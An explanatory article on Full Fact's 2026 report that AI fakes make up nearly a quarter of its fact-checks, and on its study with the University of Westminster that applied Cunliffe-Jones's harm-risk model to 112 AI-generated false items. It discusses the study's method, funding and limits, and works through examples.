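# Full Fact's finding that AI fakes make up nearly a quarter of its fact-checks

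## What Full Fact reported in October 2026

On 5 October 2026, Full Fact, a British charity that checks claims made in public life, reported that AI-generated false content "now makes up nearly a quarter of everything we fact ..." (*What's the harm?*, 2026). The same day, it reported the results of a study with the University of Westminster, *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*. Researchers examined 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered false content that circulated in the UK between 1 January 2025 and 31 March 2026. They judged that 46 of them (41.1%) had a substantive potential for harm, meaning that the conditions existed for the claim to cause, or help to cause, a specific and verifiable injury. The other 66 had very limited potential or none.

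The two percentages cannot be combined, because they are shares of different things. The figure of nearly a quarter is a share of everything that Full Fact's staff chose to check, while the 41.1% is a share of a set of examples that Full Fact calls a snapshot and not an exhaustive sample. Neither result supports multiplying the two to conclude that about a tenth of the charity's work deals with dangerous AI fakes.

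### The charity and its fact-checks

Full Fact says its founders set out in 2010 to raise the standards of British politics and journalism. It mainly publishes fact-checks, articles that each test one public claim against evidence and give a verdict. It says it published just over 643 of them in 2025, along with 196 explainers and blog posts. The charity also campaigns for changes in the law, runs training courses and builds AI software that other fact-checking organisations use.

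Full Fact's staff find claims by following senior politicians' morning broadcast interviews and by working a rota that covers newspapers, websites and social media. Software helps, mostly by matching new statements to claims the team has already checked. This turns up far more claims than a small team can write about. In April 2025, Full Fact (2025) explained that it chooses among them by considering how prominent the speaker is, how often people repeat the claim, how much harm it might do, whether it is going viral, whether it is new, and whether readers have asked about it. Staff also consider whether they can attach their finding to social media posts through a partnership with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The charity conceded that none of this is "an exact science". In *How we fact check*, Full Fact says it gives priority to the claims with the most potential to damage people's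 lives, so staff have usually considered the harm an AI fake might do before they fact-check it.

Once the team has picked a claim, a researcher works out what it means, including any unstated assumptions, and contacts the person who made it unless the source is obvious. The researcher then gathers evidence, aiming for at least two sources on the central point, and sometimes consults outside experts. The finished article opens with a summary of the claim and the conclusion, and a second researcher reviews it before publication. Full Fact then asks politicians, newspapers and others to correct the record, and in 2025 it obtained 74 corrections and clarifications. This process works less well for an anonymous Facebook video than for a minister's misquoted statistic, because there is often nobody to contact and no dataset to consult, and the researcher has to establish whether the footage is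 real.

### Who pays for it

Full Fact's *Funding* gives a total income of £3,054,478 for 2025. Individual donors gave the largest listed sum, £426,692 including tax relief on gifts. Meta came next with £342,712, about 11% of the total, for work under its third-party fact-checking programme. Outside organisations in the programme check posts on Meta's platforms, and the amount Meta pays Full Fact depends on how much checking it does. Other large sums came from a European network of fact-checkers (£259,726) and charitable foundations.

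Google used to matter more to Full Fact than any of these. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss* that Google and funds it supports provided more than £1 million of the charity's £2.9 million income in 2024. In October 2025 Full Fact announced that all of that funding had ended or would not continue. The charity cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its workforce. Its head of public affairs, Mark Frankel, told Tobitt in mid-2026 that it was probably producing fewer fact-checks than a year earlier, so the share about AI fakes is probably a percentage of a smaller total.

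Full Fact says its funders have no say in what it publishes. Supporters of Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats sit on its board, but its *Frequently asked questions* assigns day-to-day editorial decisions to the chief executive, not the trustees. Full Fact still stands to gain when the public worries about misinformation and political deepfakes, because it raises money to fight the first and lobbies Parliament for rules on the second. This is a reason to look closely at how it counted, but it isn't evidence that the count is wrong.

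### Four terms

Misinformation is false or misleading information that people spread without intending to deceive. In 2025 Full Fact investigated a much-repeated claim that the UK has the 12th largest "female health gap" in the world. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) records that corrections followed from the libraries of both Houses of Parliament, the Scottish government, the Lancet and the BMJ, among others. These institutions seem to have had little reason to mislead anyone about women's health.

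Disinformation is false or manipulated information that someone spreads to deceive. In December 2025 Full Fact published an investigation into videos that impersonated doctors to promote health products with bogus endorsements. These videos are disinformation because faking a doctor's endorsement is deliberate.

An AI fake is false or misleading video, audio, images or text that someone generated or altered with AI. Full Fact's *Fake video of woman complaining about church bells was made with AI* (2026) covers a recent example, in which a woman appears to call for an end to Sunday-morning church bells, saying the noise disturbs Muslims. AI generated both the video and her complaint.

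A deepfake is an AI fake that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Full Fact checked one viral video that used AI to make it look as though Elon Musk had recently predicted that water shortages could kill more than a billion people by 2030.

Misinformation and disinformation differ by intent, while "AI fake" and "deepfake" describe how content is made, so several of these labels can apply to one video. The false doctors, for example, are both disinformation and deepfakes. Intent can also change as people share a clip. Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026) traced an AI-made explosion that had circulated since 2025 before people shared it with false claims about Ukrainian military losses. Some of them may have known it was false and others may have believed it, and a fact-checker can rarely tell which. Full Fact and Westminster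 avoided this problem by including both misinformation and disinformation in their 112 items.

Some cases are also hard to classify as AI fakes. Full Fact has written about a widely shared clip of the philosopher Hannah Arendt lecturing on totalitarianism. The lecture is AI-generated, but the words paraphrase her published work. The harm study's sample also included false statements by chatbots, where a program may have given someone a wrong answer without anyone forging anything.

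### From four fact-checks to "nearly a quarter"

Full Fact had already reported a rise in AI misinformation in December 2025. Early that year, based on what it had seen in 2024, it had predicted that AI would be a relatively small part of the year's misinformation. By December its editor, Steve Nowottny, was describing AI as "absolutely routine" in the team's work. He wrote that the team suspected AI was involved in four of the fact-checks it published in November 2024 and at least 27 of those it published in October 2025. He attributed the rise partly to a flood of false claims about personal freedoms, which often used AI.

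Nowottny cautioned that Full Fact was not "attempting to quantify this in any rigorous way" and said the change was clear "anecdotally at least". That caution is worth repeating with the counts, because they cover two single months and record suspected AI involvement, which is looser than a finding that AI made the content. One prolific line of false stories could also make one month's count very different from the next. Full Fact's annual review repeated both numbers without the caution, and in June 2026 Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) brought them to a wider readership. Despite the limits of the counts, careless counting is unlikely to explain all of a rise from four to 27.

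The monthly counts and the October 2026 figure do not form a trend. Full Fact's 2025 total averages about 54 fact-checks a month, so the 27 counted in October 2025 would be half of an average month, well above "nearly a quarter". October 2025 may have been unusually busy, or the charity may have counted suspected AI involvement in one case and used a stricter test in the other. Plotting the two figures together might lead readers to conclude that the share of AI fakes had halved, which nobody at Full Fact has suggested.

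The phrase "nearly a quarter" comes from the one-sentence summary of a three-minute article that Full Fact files under Comment. The summary gives no exact percentage, and the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure. The word "now" could refer to a month, to 2026 so far or to a longer period. It is also unclear whether the count includes real photographs with one AI-altered detail, or fact-checks in which the researcher suspected AI but couldn't confirm it. Full Fact's AI topic page collects claims "fully or partially generated by AI", which suggests a broad count, but Full Fact may not have used that definition for the statistic.

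### Who made the harm study

The study of 112 items is more clearly defined, with a stated period and a named method. Full Fact and the University of Westminster produced it with money from the Challenge Fund, a grant programme of the UK's AI Security Institute.

The AI Security Institute, which paid for the study, is a research body inside the British government. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and much of its work is testing leading AI systems before companies release them. The AI Security Institute's *About* puts its funding at £66 million a year. It lists among the institute's research areas the ways AI could influence people's views and the resilience of society as AI spreads, the two areas closest to a study of AI fakes. The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the summer of 2026,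 when the government broke up that department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the institute to the Cabinet Office and gave responsibility for online safety and for misinformation and disinformation to the culture department, so the ministers who would act on the study are in a different department from the institute.

Ministers launched the £5 million Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, announcing it in the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. It pays for research into AI misuse, the protection of critical systems and human oversight of AI, among other questions. Universities and non-profit organisations in Britain and abroad may apply, and the AI Security Institute's *Grants* puts awards at £50,000 to £200,000. The programme favours work that would not happen without the money. Institute staff help shortlisted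 applicants refine their proposals. Once a project starts, the institute pays monthly in arrears against milestones and expects progress reports and regular meetings. Many public funders work in a similar way, but the arrangement brings a government body close to the design of the research.

That closeness is relevant because Full Fact's *Donation refusal policy* rules out charitable donations from government. Whether a research grant would count depends on how the policy defines a donation, though payment for agreed work differs from a gift. The Charity Commission's *Financial history FULL FACT* shows that the charity already received £27,700 from government contracts in 2024. Full Fact's list of 2025 funders, which covers sums above £25,000, does not include the institute.

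The University of Westminster contributed the method. Peter Cunliffe-Jones, a former journalist who founded the fact-checking organisation Africa Check in 2012, joined the university as a visiting researcher in 2019 and spent four years on a model for judging whether a false claim could cause a specific harm. He set it out in a 2025 book, *Fake News – What's the Harm?*. Full Fact's October headline repeats the book's subtitle because Joseph O'Leary, the Full Fact training manager who wrote the article, had helped to turn the model into something fact-checkers could use. *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*, from the university's media research institute, CAMRI, names O'Leary, Cayley Clifford of Africa Check and Estelle Péard of the news agency AFP as the three fact-checkers who developed the model's two practical tools with Cunliffe-Jones. They tried the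 tools out for six months in 2024.

O'Leary was reporting results from tools he had helped to build, in an article published by the organisation that had used them. He knows how the tools work better than almost anyone, but he is not a disinterested judge of them. Elohim Monard Rivas and Naomi Mine, doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, provided outside scrutiny at the trial stage by studying how the fact-checkers had used the tools. The researchers found the tools useful for picking out consequential claims, but warned that different people and organisations would struggle to apply such a complex model consistently.

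## How the study judged whether a fake could cause harm

Full Fact and Westminster judged the 112 items with Cunliffe-Jones's harm-risk model. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) defines a harm as a substantive, objectively verifiable injury to the interests of a person, a group or society. Such harms include damage to physical health, violence and unrest, distorted public policy, and losses to businesses or the economy.

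A false belief or a passing emotion does not count as harm by itself. Cunliffe-Jones's *Database guide*, which explains the cases behind the model, includes a post that claimed to show a South African government employee playing solitaire while the public waited. The post made people angry but did not substantively change what they understood or did, so their anger did not meet the definition of harm.

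The study's idea of harm is narrower than the everyday one in one respect and wider in another. Many people would say that a fake video harms a voter simply by deceiving her about a candidate, but under the model her false belief matters only if it could lead to some further injury. Most people who call a video harmful mean that it has hurt someone, while the study's 41.1% also includes videos that could hurt someone but may never do so.

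### Precedent and present conditions

A claim must pass two tests before a fact-checker can say it has a substantive potential for harm. First, existing research must show that claims of the same kind have caused or contributed to such a harm. Second, evidence about the particular claim, its audience and the circumstances must show that the conditions for the harm exist. Cunliffe-Jones calls this a "dual key approach".

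The research on past harm comes partly from his own cases and partly from other people's studies. He cites a study of HIV patients in Tanzania who took their antiretroviral drugs less reliably while seeking a cure from a healer in Loliondo. A fact-checker assessing a video promoting a new miracle cure could therefore point to a real case in which a similar promise led people away from effective treatment. The fact-checker would still have to show that people who might give up their medicine were seeing the video and taking it seriously.

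Requiring a precedent stops fact-checkers from inventing far-fetched chains of events. But if AI fakes began to hurt people in a new way, a fact-checker who applied the test strictly would have to pass over them until researchers had documented the harm. This probably affects few of the fakes that Full Fact sees, since bogus cures and invented quotations are much older than AI.

### Is the claim substantively false?

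The fact-checker determines whether the conditions for harm exist by asking, in order, how false the claim is, how many people believe it, and whether those people could and would act on it.

A claim is substantively false if anyone who believes it would misunderstand its main point, and only narrowly inaccurate if its errors leave that understanding intact. Cunliffe-Jones's example of a narrow inaccuracy is a news report that names the wrong type of plane in an air crash but correctly tells readers that a plane crashed, why it crashed and how many people died. A report that names the wrong winner of an election is substantively false. So is a claim whose details are all correct, if presenting them out of context creates a false impression.

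If a claim is only narrowly inaccurate, the fact-checker records no potential for harm as misinformation and stops there. This includes AI content, because the test concerns what viewers come to believe, not how someone made the video. Full Fact classed 18 of the 112 items as narrowly inaccurate. The line can be hard to draw. A viewer who takes the AI-generated Hannah Arendt lecture as real gets a fair idea of what Arendt thought but a wrong idea of what she said on camera, and the fact-checker has to decide which matters more.

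If a claim is substantively false, the fact-checker records a "broad disinformation effect", meaning that the claim adds very slightly to people's reasons for distrusting information. Nobody measures whether a particular video has reduced trust, so the label adds little to the finding that the video is substantively false. The model also covers the opposite mistake, in which people become too distrustful because they believe an accurate claim is false. For example, someone might dismiss genuine footage as AI-made.

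### Do enough people believe it?

Most harms require somebody to believe the claim, or at least to think it likely enough to act on, and the number of people who must believe it depends on the harm. In Cunliffe-Jones's cases, people tried to buy a fake medicine or rushed to protect children from an imaginary danger because they thought the story was probably true.

In 2016 many thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" story, which falsely claimed that powerful people were abusing children held in the cellar of a Washington pizza restaurant. Only one of them attacked the restaurant, a gunman who was later sentenced to four years in prison. A fake medicine can also cause harm if just one person takes it. But it takes thousands of people for a boycott to seriously damage a large company or for a false story to change the result of an election.

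The fact-checker therefore starts with the harm, estimates whether it would take one person, dozens or hundreds, or thousands, and then looks at how far the claim has spread and how people have responded. The best evidence is what people have said or done, including their reactions online. Where there is no such evidence, the fact-checker estimates belief from five factors that earlier research has linked to credibility:

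- how plausible the claim is
- how easily people can take it in
- whether they have met it before and whether it fits a story they already know
- how strongly it affects their emotions
- how credible its source seems to be

AI can help a forger with most of these. A short, realistic video is easy to take in, and a deepfake of a real doctor uses that doctor's credibility. Cheap tools also make it easy to repeat the same story in many versions.

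The model may give too much weight to online reactions. Cunliffe-Jones says research has shown that they reliably indicate belief, and cites a 2013 paper by Michal Kosinski and colleagues. They found that a person's Facebook likes can predict private traits such as political views, but did not test whether someone who comments on a particular video believes what it shows. An angry comment may come from a believer, from someone who suspects the video is fake but likes its message, or from an automated account.

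The belief question also does little to separate dangerous claims from harmless ones when one believer is enough to cause harm, because a video watched by a million people will almost certainly have convinced someone. When the possible harm is violence, the result therefore depends mainly on whether a believer is likely to act.

### When nobody has to believe it

Before estimating belief in a claim, the fact-checker considers whether it could do harm even if nobody thinks it is true. Cunliffe-Jones found three ways this can happen. A false claim can damage the mental health of a vulnerable person, such as someone traumatised by earlier events. Criminals can use a sensational story as clickbait to spread a computer virus, which infects sceptics' computers as easily as believers'. And a bureaucracy can adopt a false number and act on it automatically. For example, if a funding formula uses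 a false population figure, the money goes to the wrong places whatever officials think of the figure.

Sexual deepfakes seem to belong here too, since they can distress the person shown even when every viewer knows they are fake. But the mental-health cases in Cunliffe-Jones's research involved people already traumatised by earlier events, and the fact-checker is meant to look for such a history. A fact-checker who applied this strictly might therefore miss a victim who had been well before the deepfake appeared.

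### Could believers act, and would they?

Many people may believe a falsehood without acting on it, so the fact-checker has to find that they have both the capacity and the motivation to act in a way that would cause the harm. The *Database guide* gives the example of false figures about the popularity of Kenyan politicians, which circulated in 2019. Readers' responses suggested that the figures misled them, but the next election was three years away, so they had no opportunity to act on that belief.

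An audience's capacity to cause harm depends on its power as well as its size. A false statistic that convinces one health minister could change medical treatment across a whole country, but it might have no effect if it convinces thousands of people with no say in health policy. Location matters too, since a rumour about a hospital is more dangerous among people who live near enough to attack it.

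Full Fact and Westminster counted both harm that follows directly from one claim and cumulative effects, which arise only when people see the same or similar false claims over time. For instance, one fake video about wind farms is unlikely to change climate policy, but hundreds might turn enough voters against a policy for ministers to drop it.

The definition of harm seems to leave out changes of opinion, but counting cumulative effects brings some of them back in. Two of the eight fields in which the study found potential for harm are susceptibility to false conspiracy theories and public attitudes that influence political and social events. Cunliffe-Jones can reasonably argue that opinions lead to votes, policies and sometimes riots. But those events have many other causes, and it is much harder to verify what a video contributed to them than to verify that someone lost money to a fraudulent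 advert.

Fact-checkers also have a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as "similar". They will usually find a handful of other videos about the same invented incident, but if they include every false claim about immigration, they will find an enormous number and could argue that almost any new one adds to a cumulative effect.

### The African cases behind the model

Cunliffe-Jones (2025) presented the model in *Fake News* as a way to tell harmful falsehoods from harmless ones, and he wanted it to restrain governments as well as alert fact-checkers. It is the last of four ideas in the book. The others are that "information disorder" involves more than misinformation, that false claims offline can cause as much trouble as those online, and that misleading policymakers can be as bad as misleading the public. When he announced the model's trial in a University of Westminster statement (2024),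 he complained that many countries punished people for publishing information the authorities considered false, often without any further evidence of harm. He also complained about people who denied that false information could do any damage.

Cunliffe-Jones built the model by studying 250 claims that fact-checkers had found to be false or misleading. Six organisations working in sub-Saharan Africa, including Africa Check, AFP and the BBC, had checked them between July and December 2019. For each claim he recorded 30 kinds of information, from the type of error and where the claim had spread to the scale, severity and duration of any harm. He then looked for differences between the claims that had led to harm and similar-looking claims that had not.

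Most of the claims contained some truth. One post said that Chad had the highest internet charges in the world, when one index put it in the top five of 181 countries. Examples like this help explain why the first step in the model is to assess how false a claim is, rather than to label it simply true or false.

The method's advantage is that it starts from real consequences, and the database links to the original fact-checks so other researchers can examine the evidence. But Cunliffe-Jones made the classifications himself, using claims that fact-checkers had already chosen to investigate. The claims also date from before anyone could make a convincing video from a typed description. That shouldn't much affect the three questions, which apply equally to a forged letter or a rumour. It is less clear whether precedents from six months in sub-Saharan Africa are a good guide to what British audiences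 will do, although the model also draws on research from elsewhere.

### The 2024 trial

The trial was the first test of whether people other than Cunliffe-Jones could use the model. Africa Check, AFP and Full Fact began it in April 2024, using two questionnaires, and planned to review hundreds of claims from Africa, the UK and the rest of Europe. CAMRI later reported results for 100 claims.

The shorter one has seven questions and helps a team decide which claims to check. The answers are provisional because nobody has established the facts yet. A team may still choose a claim with little potential for harm, perhaps because it has gone viral and would make a good lesson in spotting misinformation.

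The longer questionnaire has 14 questions, which the team answers after finishing the fact-check. The answers lead to a judgement on whether the claim has a substantive potential for harm, and record how the harm could happen and whom it could affect. A fact-checker is supposed to write, for example, that a claim could lead people with a particular illness to stop taking an effective drug, not just that it could affect health. The team also records who made the claim, how it spread and whether people are repeating it. CAMRI warned that the kinds of harm found in the trial reflected the countries involved and the election campaigns under way at the time, so a different sample would probably produce a different mix.

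Monard Rivas and Mine, who evaluated the trial, found that the shorter questionnaire made fact-checkers think more critically before they pursued a claim. It helped them notice dangers they had missed at first and quickly set aside claims with little potential for harm. The researchers also valued the longer questionnaire because it built a collection of cases that organisations could compare.

In response to their warning about consistency, CAMRI said the questionnaires needed changes and users needed better training. The evaluators also recommended keeping a full record of every claim put through the model, including those judged harmless, so that researchers could later check whether the judgements were valid.

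A questionnaire can make people think more carefully and still lead them to different answers, so the praise and the warning are compatible. Researchers usually measure consistency by having two people score the same claims separately and counting how often they agree, but CAMRI's account of the trial doesn't include that figure. In July 2026, three months before Full Fact announced its results, Cunliffe-Jones still described consistency as a challenge. Without a measure of agreement, it is hard to know how much the 41.1% would change if a different team scored the same 112 items.

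Technology companies paid for some of this work. The Facebook Journalism Project, the Google News Initiative and the philanthropic organisation Luminate supported the early research in 2020. The Google News Initiative and YouTube funded the 2024 trial. The technology companies run platforms where false claims spread, and could benefit from a method that rates much of that material as harmless. Cunliffe-Jones says the 2020 funders neither sought nor had any influence over the research, and nothing in the model's design obviously favours them.

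### Two videos put through the questions

Two AI fake videos that Full Fact checked in late 2026 illustrate how the model works and where its users might disagree. Neither video was in the study, whose sample ended in March 2026.

The first is the video of a woman complaining that church bells disturb Muslims. Freethinkers International's *Fact check* (2026), a summary of Full Fact's article, adds that the caption claimed there would be no more church bells in Christian countries. The writing on a noticeboard was warped, a man's lips did not match the speech, and Meta's detector found the invisible watermark the company adds to AI content.

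The video is substantively false because it claims to show somebody making this demand, and nobody in it exists. The most obvious possible harm is abuse of Muslims. The study lists this among the potential outcomes of the items it examined, so a precedent probably exists. One person who believed the video could carry out that abuse, and some commenters treated the scene as real. Most of the factors that make a claim credible also suggest the video could cause harm, because it is easy to follow and likely to anger people who feel that Christian customs are under threat.

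It also fits a story found in other fakes. In August, Full Fact's *Videos of woman in niqab telling police ‘you can’t arrest me’* (2026) examined AI clips of a supermarket arrest that several Facebook accounts had shared. Full Fact published *Video supposedly showing Muslim woman telling people to ‘cover up’ is fake* (2026) at the end of October.

The evidence that anyone would act on the video is weaker. Viewers have the capacity to cause harm, since anybody can shout at a stranger in the street, but the claim as Full Fact describes it names no person or mosque to target. Comments that treat the scene as real show that people believe it, but don't show that they intend to hurt anyone. A direct attack because of this one video seems unlikely. A cumulative effect is more plausible, because a viewer who sees many such fakes may become more hostile to Muslims and more willing to abuse them.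 On balance, a fact-checker could reasonably find a substantive potential for harm through repetition, though a stricter one might first ask for evidence of motivation.

The England-flag video gives a different result. Full Fact's *AI-generated video of England flag hung on building works shared online* (2026) examined a Facebook clip of a large St George's flag on the scaffolding of a building site. Nonsense text and body parts that merged into surrounding structures showed that the clip was made with AI.

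The video looks substantively false, because its whole claim is that the flag hung there, and it never did. The more natural reading is that it shows an event that did not happen, which gives it a broad disinformation effect. Someone could object that people in England do hang flags on buildings, so a viewer who believes the clip learns nothing very wrong about the country.

Even if thousands of people believed that a builder had put up a big flag, it is hard to name an injury that would result or anything they would do about it. A fact-checker would probably record very limited potential for harm, or none.

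A later AI clip, covered in Full Fact's *Video of England flags hanging from flats* (2026), complicates this answer. In it, residents had supposedly hung flags from their balconies after someone told a neighbour to take his down. Repeated versions of this grievance could persuade people that somebody is stopping them from flying their national flag. If the fact-checker groups the scaffolding clip with this one, it too might contribute to a cumulative effect. That seems a stretch, because the scaffolding clip as described contains no grievance, but the model does not define exactly when two claims count as similar.

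## The case that AI fakes are a growing source of harm

Full Fact and Westminster say in their study that more people in the UK see AI-generated and AI-altered false content "than ever before", and that this exposes them to a growing range of harms. In an article published the same day, Full Fact said such content was no longer "a fringe curiosity". They argue that AI fakes are multiplying, that most seriously mislead anyone who believes them, and that repetition can make a claim dangerous even if a single video would do little harm.

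### Results for the 112 items

The researchers classed 94 of the 112 items (83.9%) as substantively false and 18 (16.1%) as only narrowly inaccurate. They judged that 46 items (41.1%) had a substantive potential for specific harm, while 66 (58.9%) had very limited potential or none. The harm-risk model rules out specific harm from narrowly inaccurate claims, so all 46 must be among the 94 substantively false items. The other 48 substantively false items had little or no such potential.

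| Judgement | Items | Share of the 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantively false, with potential for specific harm | 46 | 41.1% |
| Substantively false, with very limited potential or none | 48 | 42.9% |
| Only narrowly inaccurate | 18 | 16.1% |

Just under half of the substantively false items (46 of 94, or 49%) therefore had the potential to cause a specific harm. Full Fact and Westminster counted items with potential "to cause or have caused or contributed to" a harm, so the 46 may include some that have already caused one, but the total doesn't show how many.

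The researchers more or less cleared 66 items, which makes their judgement of the other 46 more believable. A method that found danger in every AI fake would not help fact-checkers decide which ones to worry about.

People across the UK saw the 112 items tens of millions of times. Even 20 million views would average almost 180,000 per item. A few viral videos probably account for much of the total, though, and some people will have watched the same clip more than once. Large audiences matter most for harms that occur only if thousands of people believe a fake, such as a change in how people vote.

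### Eight fields of harm

Full Fact and Westminster sort the potential harms into eight fields. The examples below come mostly from Full Fact's other work. Full Fact published many of them after the study period ended in March 2026, so those are probably not among the 112 items, though some older ones may be.

Social unrest and vigilante violence come first on the list. A false story can give angry people a target and a reason to act immediately, as happened in Britain in the riots that followed the Southport murders of July 2024. Intersec (2026), a security magazine, describes how extremist groups used rumours to organise anti-Muslim protests, which led to attacks on migrant communities, injuries to police officers and days of violence. At the same time, AI-generated songs urged people to "hunt down" groups associated with the attacker. The rumours seem to have mattered more than the songs,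 and all of this happened before the study period. But the riots show that some people in Britain will turn violent over a false claim. Full Fact has since checked a video, made with AI from an old image, that shows attackers setting upon a group carrying an anti-fascist flag. A single video like that could provoke revenge or encourage imitators.

The second field is abuse serious enough to affect people's health or behaviour. The researchers mention abuse of Jews, Muslims, trans people and members of the police. An AI fake can encourage such abuse by making a whole community look responsible for an invented, offensive demand. In Full Fact's example about church bells, viewers hear that the bells disturb Muslims. In the video it checked in October 2026, a supposedly Muslim woman tells people to "cover up". Someone who wants footage like this can now generate it by typing the demand, whereas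 before AI video they had to find a real person saying something objectionable or hire an actor.

Financial harm from scams and hoaxes has the simplest mechanism of the eight. A victim trusts the person in the video, pays, and loses money. The deepfakes of doctors that Full Fact investigated in December 2025 work this way, using a doctor's reputation to sell health products. They circulated during the study's period and may be among the 112. Financial losses are also easy to verify because payments usually leave a record.

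Those videos could also fall under individual and public health, where the researchers' example is false claims about treatments. A buyer who wastes £40 on a useless supplement loses money, but she may suffer much worse harm if she also stops taking a medicine that works. The same risk arises when a chatbot gives someone a wrong answer about a treatment.

The researchers also found potential harm to the public's engagement with the police and the justice system. *Video compilation of police tackling ‘scooter thieves’ is fake* (Full Fact, August 2026) examined clips that supposedly showed officers in London stopping thieves. Visual inconsistencies indicated that the clips were AI-generated. It is hard to say how they would affect a viewer. Someone worried about theft might think better of the police, while someone who already fears the police might become less willing to report a crime or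 give evidence.

Another clip, which Full Fact checked in autumn 2026, is easier to connect with harm. In it, an AI-generated police officer supposedly tries to stop protesters from filming coaches carrying migrants. People who believe the clip may conclude that the police are hiding something and be more willing to defy a real officer at the next protest.

For climate change, the worry is that false content will alter public attitudes and, through them, government policy. Full Fact has checked two viral deepfakes about water shortages, a related subject. In one, Bill Gates appears to say that a billion people will die by 2027. The other is the Elon Musk video, which gives a similar death toll and a deadline of 2030. As Full Fact describes them, neither prediction is an argument for or against any climate policy. They might frighten people into supporting drastic measures, or they might make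 people less inclined to listen to real warnings about water once the deadlines pass without the predicted deaths.

Conspiracy theories are the seventh field. Under the model, acting on a belief in a secret plot can be a harm, as the Pizzagate gunman showed, but the belief alone is not. Full Fact has checked a video that falsely claimed the messages, photos and apps on people's phones would be viewable at any time under new plans. It has also checked an AI-generated "British Army convoy" on a UK street late at night. Most people would think little of army lorries, but someone who already believes the government is secretly preparing for war or martial law could take them as proof.

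The last and broadest field, social and political attitudes that influence events, includes material that seems entirely benign. A Full Fact investigation found that Facebook pages were publishing AI pictures of British politicians with invented stories about their kindness. Under one post, a commenter told "Nigel", presumably the Reform UK leader Nigel Farage, that it would increase his credibility, adding that "many people will vote for a person who shows compassion to animals." Another commenter called it a lovely story. The investigation led Meta to remove some of the most prolific accounts.

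The comments are fairly good evidence that some people believed the stories, and at least one commenter linked them to voting, but they are much weaker evidence that anybody changed their vote. The posts still help Full Fact's case, because a model limited to hatred, fraud and dangerous medical advice would miss them. If a politician gains support from stories of kindnesses that never happened, voters have a false reason for choosing him, even if the stories are pleasant.

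### Who could be affected

The researchers also recorded how widely each potential harm could spread. One was to a specific individual, who could have suffered abuse serious enough to affect their health or behaviour. Eight could have affected individuals from no particular group, such as people who lose money to a scam. Ten could have affected a specific group or community, and 39 could have affected much or all of society.

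These figures add up to 58 outcomes, although only 46 items had potential for specific harm. This is probably because some items could do harm in more than one way, which fits the statement by Full Fact and Westminster that each had "one or more" potential consequences. If every item had at least one outcome, 12 outcomes are left over, so at most 12 items had more than one.

About two thirds of the outcomes (39 of 58) concern society at large, but some items have more than one outcome, so the share of items may differ. The other 19 outcomes could account for at most 19 items with no society-wide effect, which leaves between 27 and 39 of the 46 items with one. More than half of the items with potential for specific harm could therefore affect a large part of the country.

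Harm that could reach many people isn't necessarily severe or likely. A scam that empties one pensioner's bank account does her serious damage but affects no one else. A video that makes voters very slightly more hostile to wind farms could affect the whole country through energy policy, but its contribution would be tiny. The researchers count how many people could be affected, so the scam falls into a smaller category than the video, although most people would probably rather see a platform remove the scam.

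Many of the society-wide outcomes probably depend on repetition. The researchers' examples are social unrest, changes in political and social attitudes, and effects on climate policy. A single video might start a riot if it appeared at the wrong moment, but it is hard to imagine one changing the country's attitude to immigration or net zero. The total of 46 combines direct harm with cumulative effects, so it can't be used to work out how many items depended on cumulative effects. A large share probably did, unless unrest accounts for most of the 39 society-wide outcomes.

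### Volume and repetition

Full Fact used to be less concerned about AI. In Press Gazette's *Politicians’ claims rather than AI fakes have kept UK election fact-checkers busy*, published during the 2024 general election campaign, Full Fact's editor, Steve Nowottny, reported "relatively few signs" of deepfakes gaining traction and said AI content had been less of a problem than expected. One fake began with real footage of the broadcaster David Dimbleby on election night in 2015, then used an imitation of his voice to announce that the Conservatives had won no seats. The news agency PA judged it "clearly fake and likely intended as satire".

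Full Fact's staff had expected trouble from AI in 2024, looked for it, and said publicly that they had found little. The surge in AI fakes that Nowottny described in December 2025 came later. This sequence makes the charity's account more persuasive, because it suggests that staff became worried in response to a change in their work.

The researchers found that more than four in five of the AI fakes they studied were substantively false and about two in five had potential for specific harm, which a count of fact-checks cannot show. If those proportions hold as the volume grows, twice as many AI fakes would mean twice as many that could cause specific harm, even if no individual video were more convincing than before.

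Repetition could make the harm grow even faster, partly for psychological reasons. Cunliffe-Jones lists it among the things that make a claim more credible, citing a 2022 paper by Lisa Fazio and colleagues on how repetition affects belief outside the laboratory. A viewer who doubts the first video of a Muslim woman making an outrageous demand may be less sceptical by the fifth, especially if each comes from a different account and seems to be independent evidence.

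The other reason is that the model includes cumulative effects, which become easier to find as more versions of a claim appear. For example, the Gates and Musk videos attribute nearly the same prediction about water to two famous people, and anyone who sees both may take the second as confirmation of the first.

AI also makes repetition easy, and old clips can be reused. Whoever attached the claim about Ukrainian losses to the old mushroom-cloud video, which Full Fact checked in October 2026, didn't need to make new footage. A clip of a large explosion with no recognisable landmarks could pass for footage of almost any war, and a fact-check of one caption may not reach people who see the same clip with another.

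False claims can also spread from social media into newspapers. Full Fact reported in 2025 that the Telegraph had corrected an article which said that a group of MPs and peers had asked Keir Starmer to fund an airport in Pakistan. Full Fact got the correction using a fact-check it had produced under its partnership with Meta. There is no sign that AI was involved in this claim, but an AI fake could spread the same way and would then have a more credible source.

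A weak point in the argument from repetition is that harm could grow more slowly than the number of fakes. The thousandth similar video may persuade very few people whom the previous 999 did not, and AI fakes compete with each other and everything else online for the same viewers' time. The proportion of dangerous items might also fall if cheap tools mainly produce more trivial clips. The study gives only one set of percentages for a single 15-month period, so it can't show whether either of these is happening.

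Cunliffe-Jones responds to this kind of uncertainty by arguing that fact-checkers have to start collecting forecasts before they can improve them. He compares the problem to predicting the weather. In 1972 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could cause a tornado in Texas, and pointed out that nobody knew how many butterflies there were or where to find them. More data and better models have since made weather forecasts much better. Cunliffe-Jones hopes that records of individual false claims will similarly improve forecasts about misinformation, although he concedes that human behaviour can depend on even more variables than the weather does.

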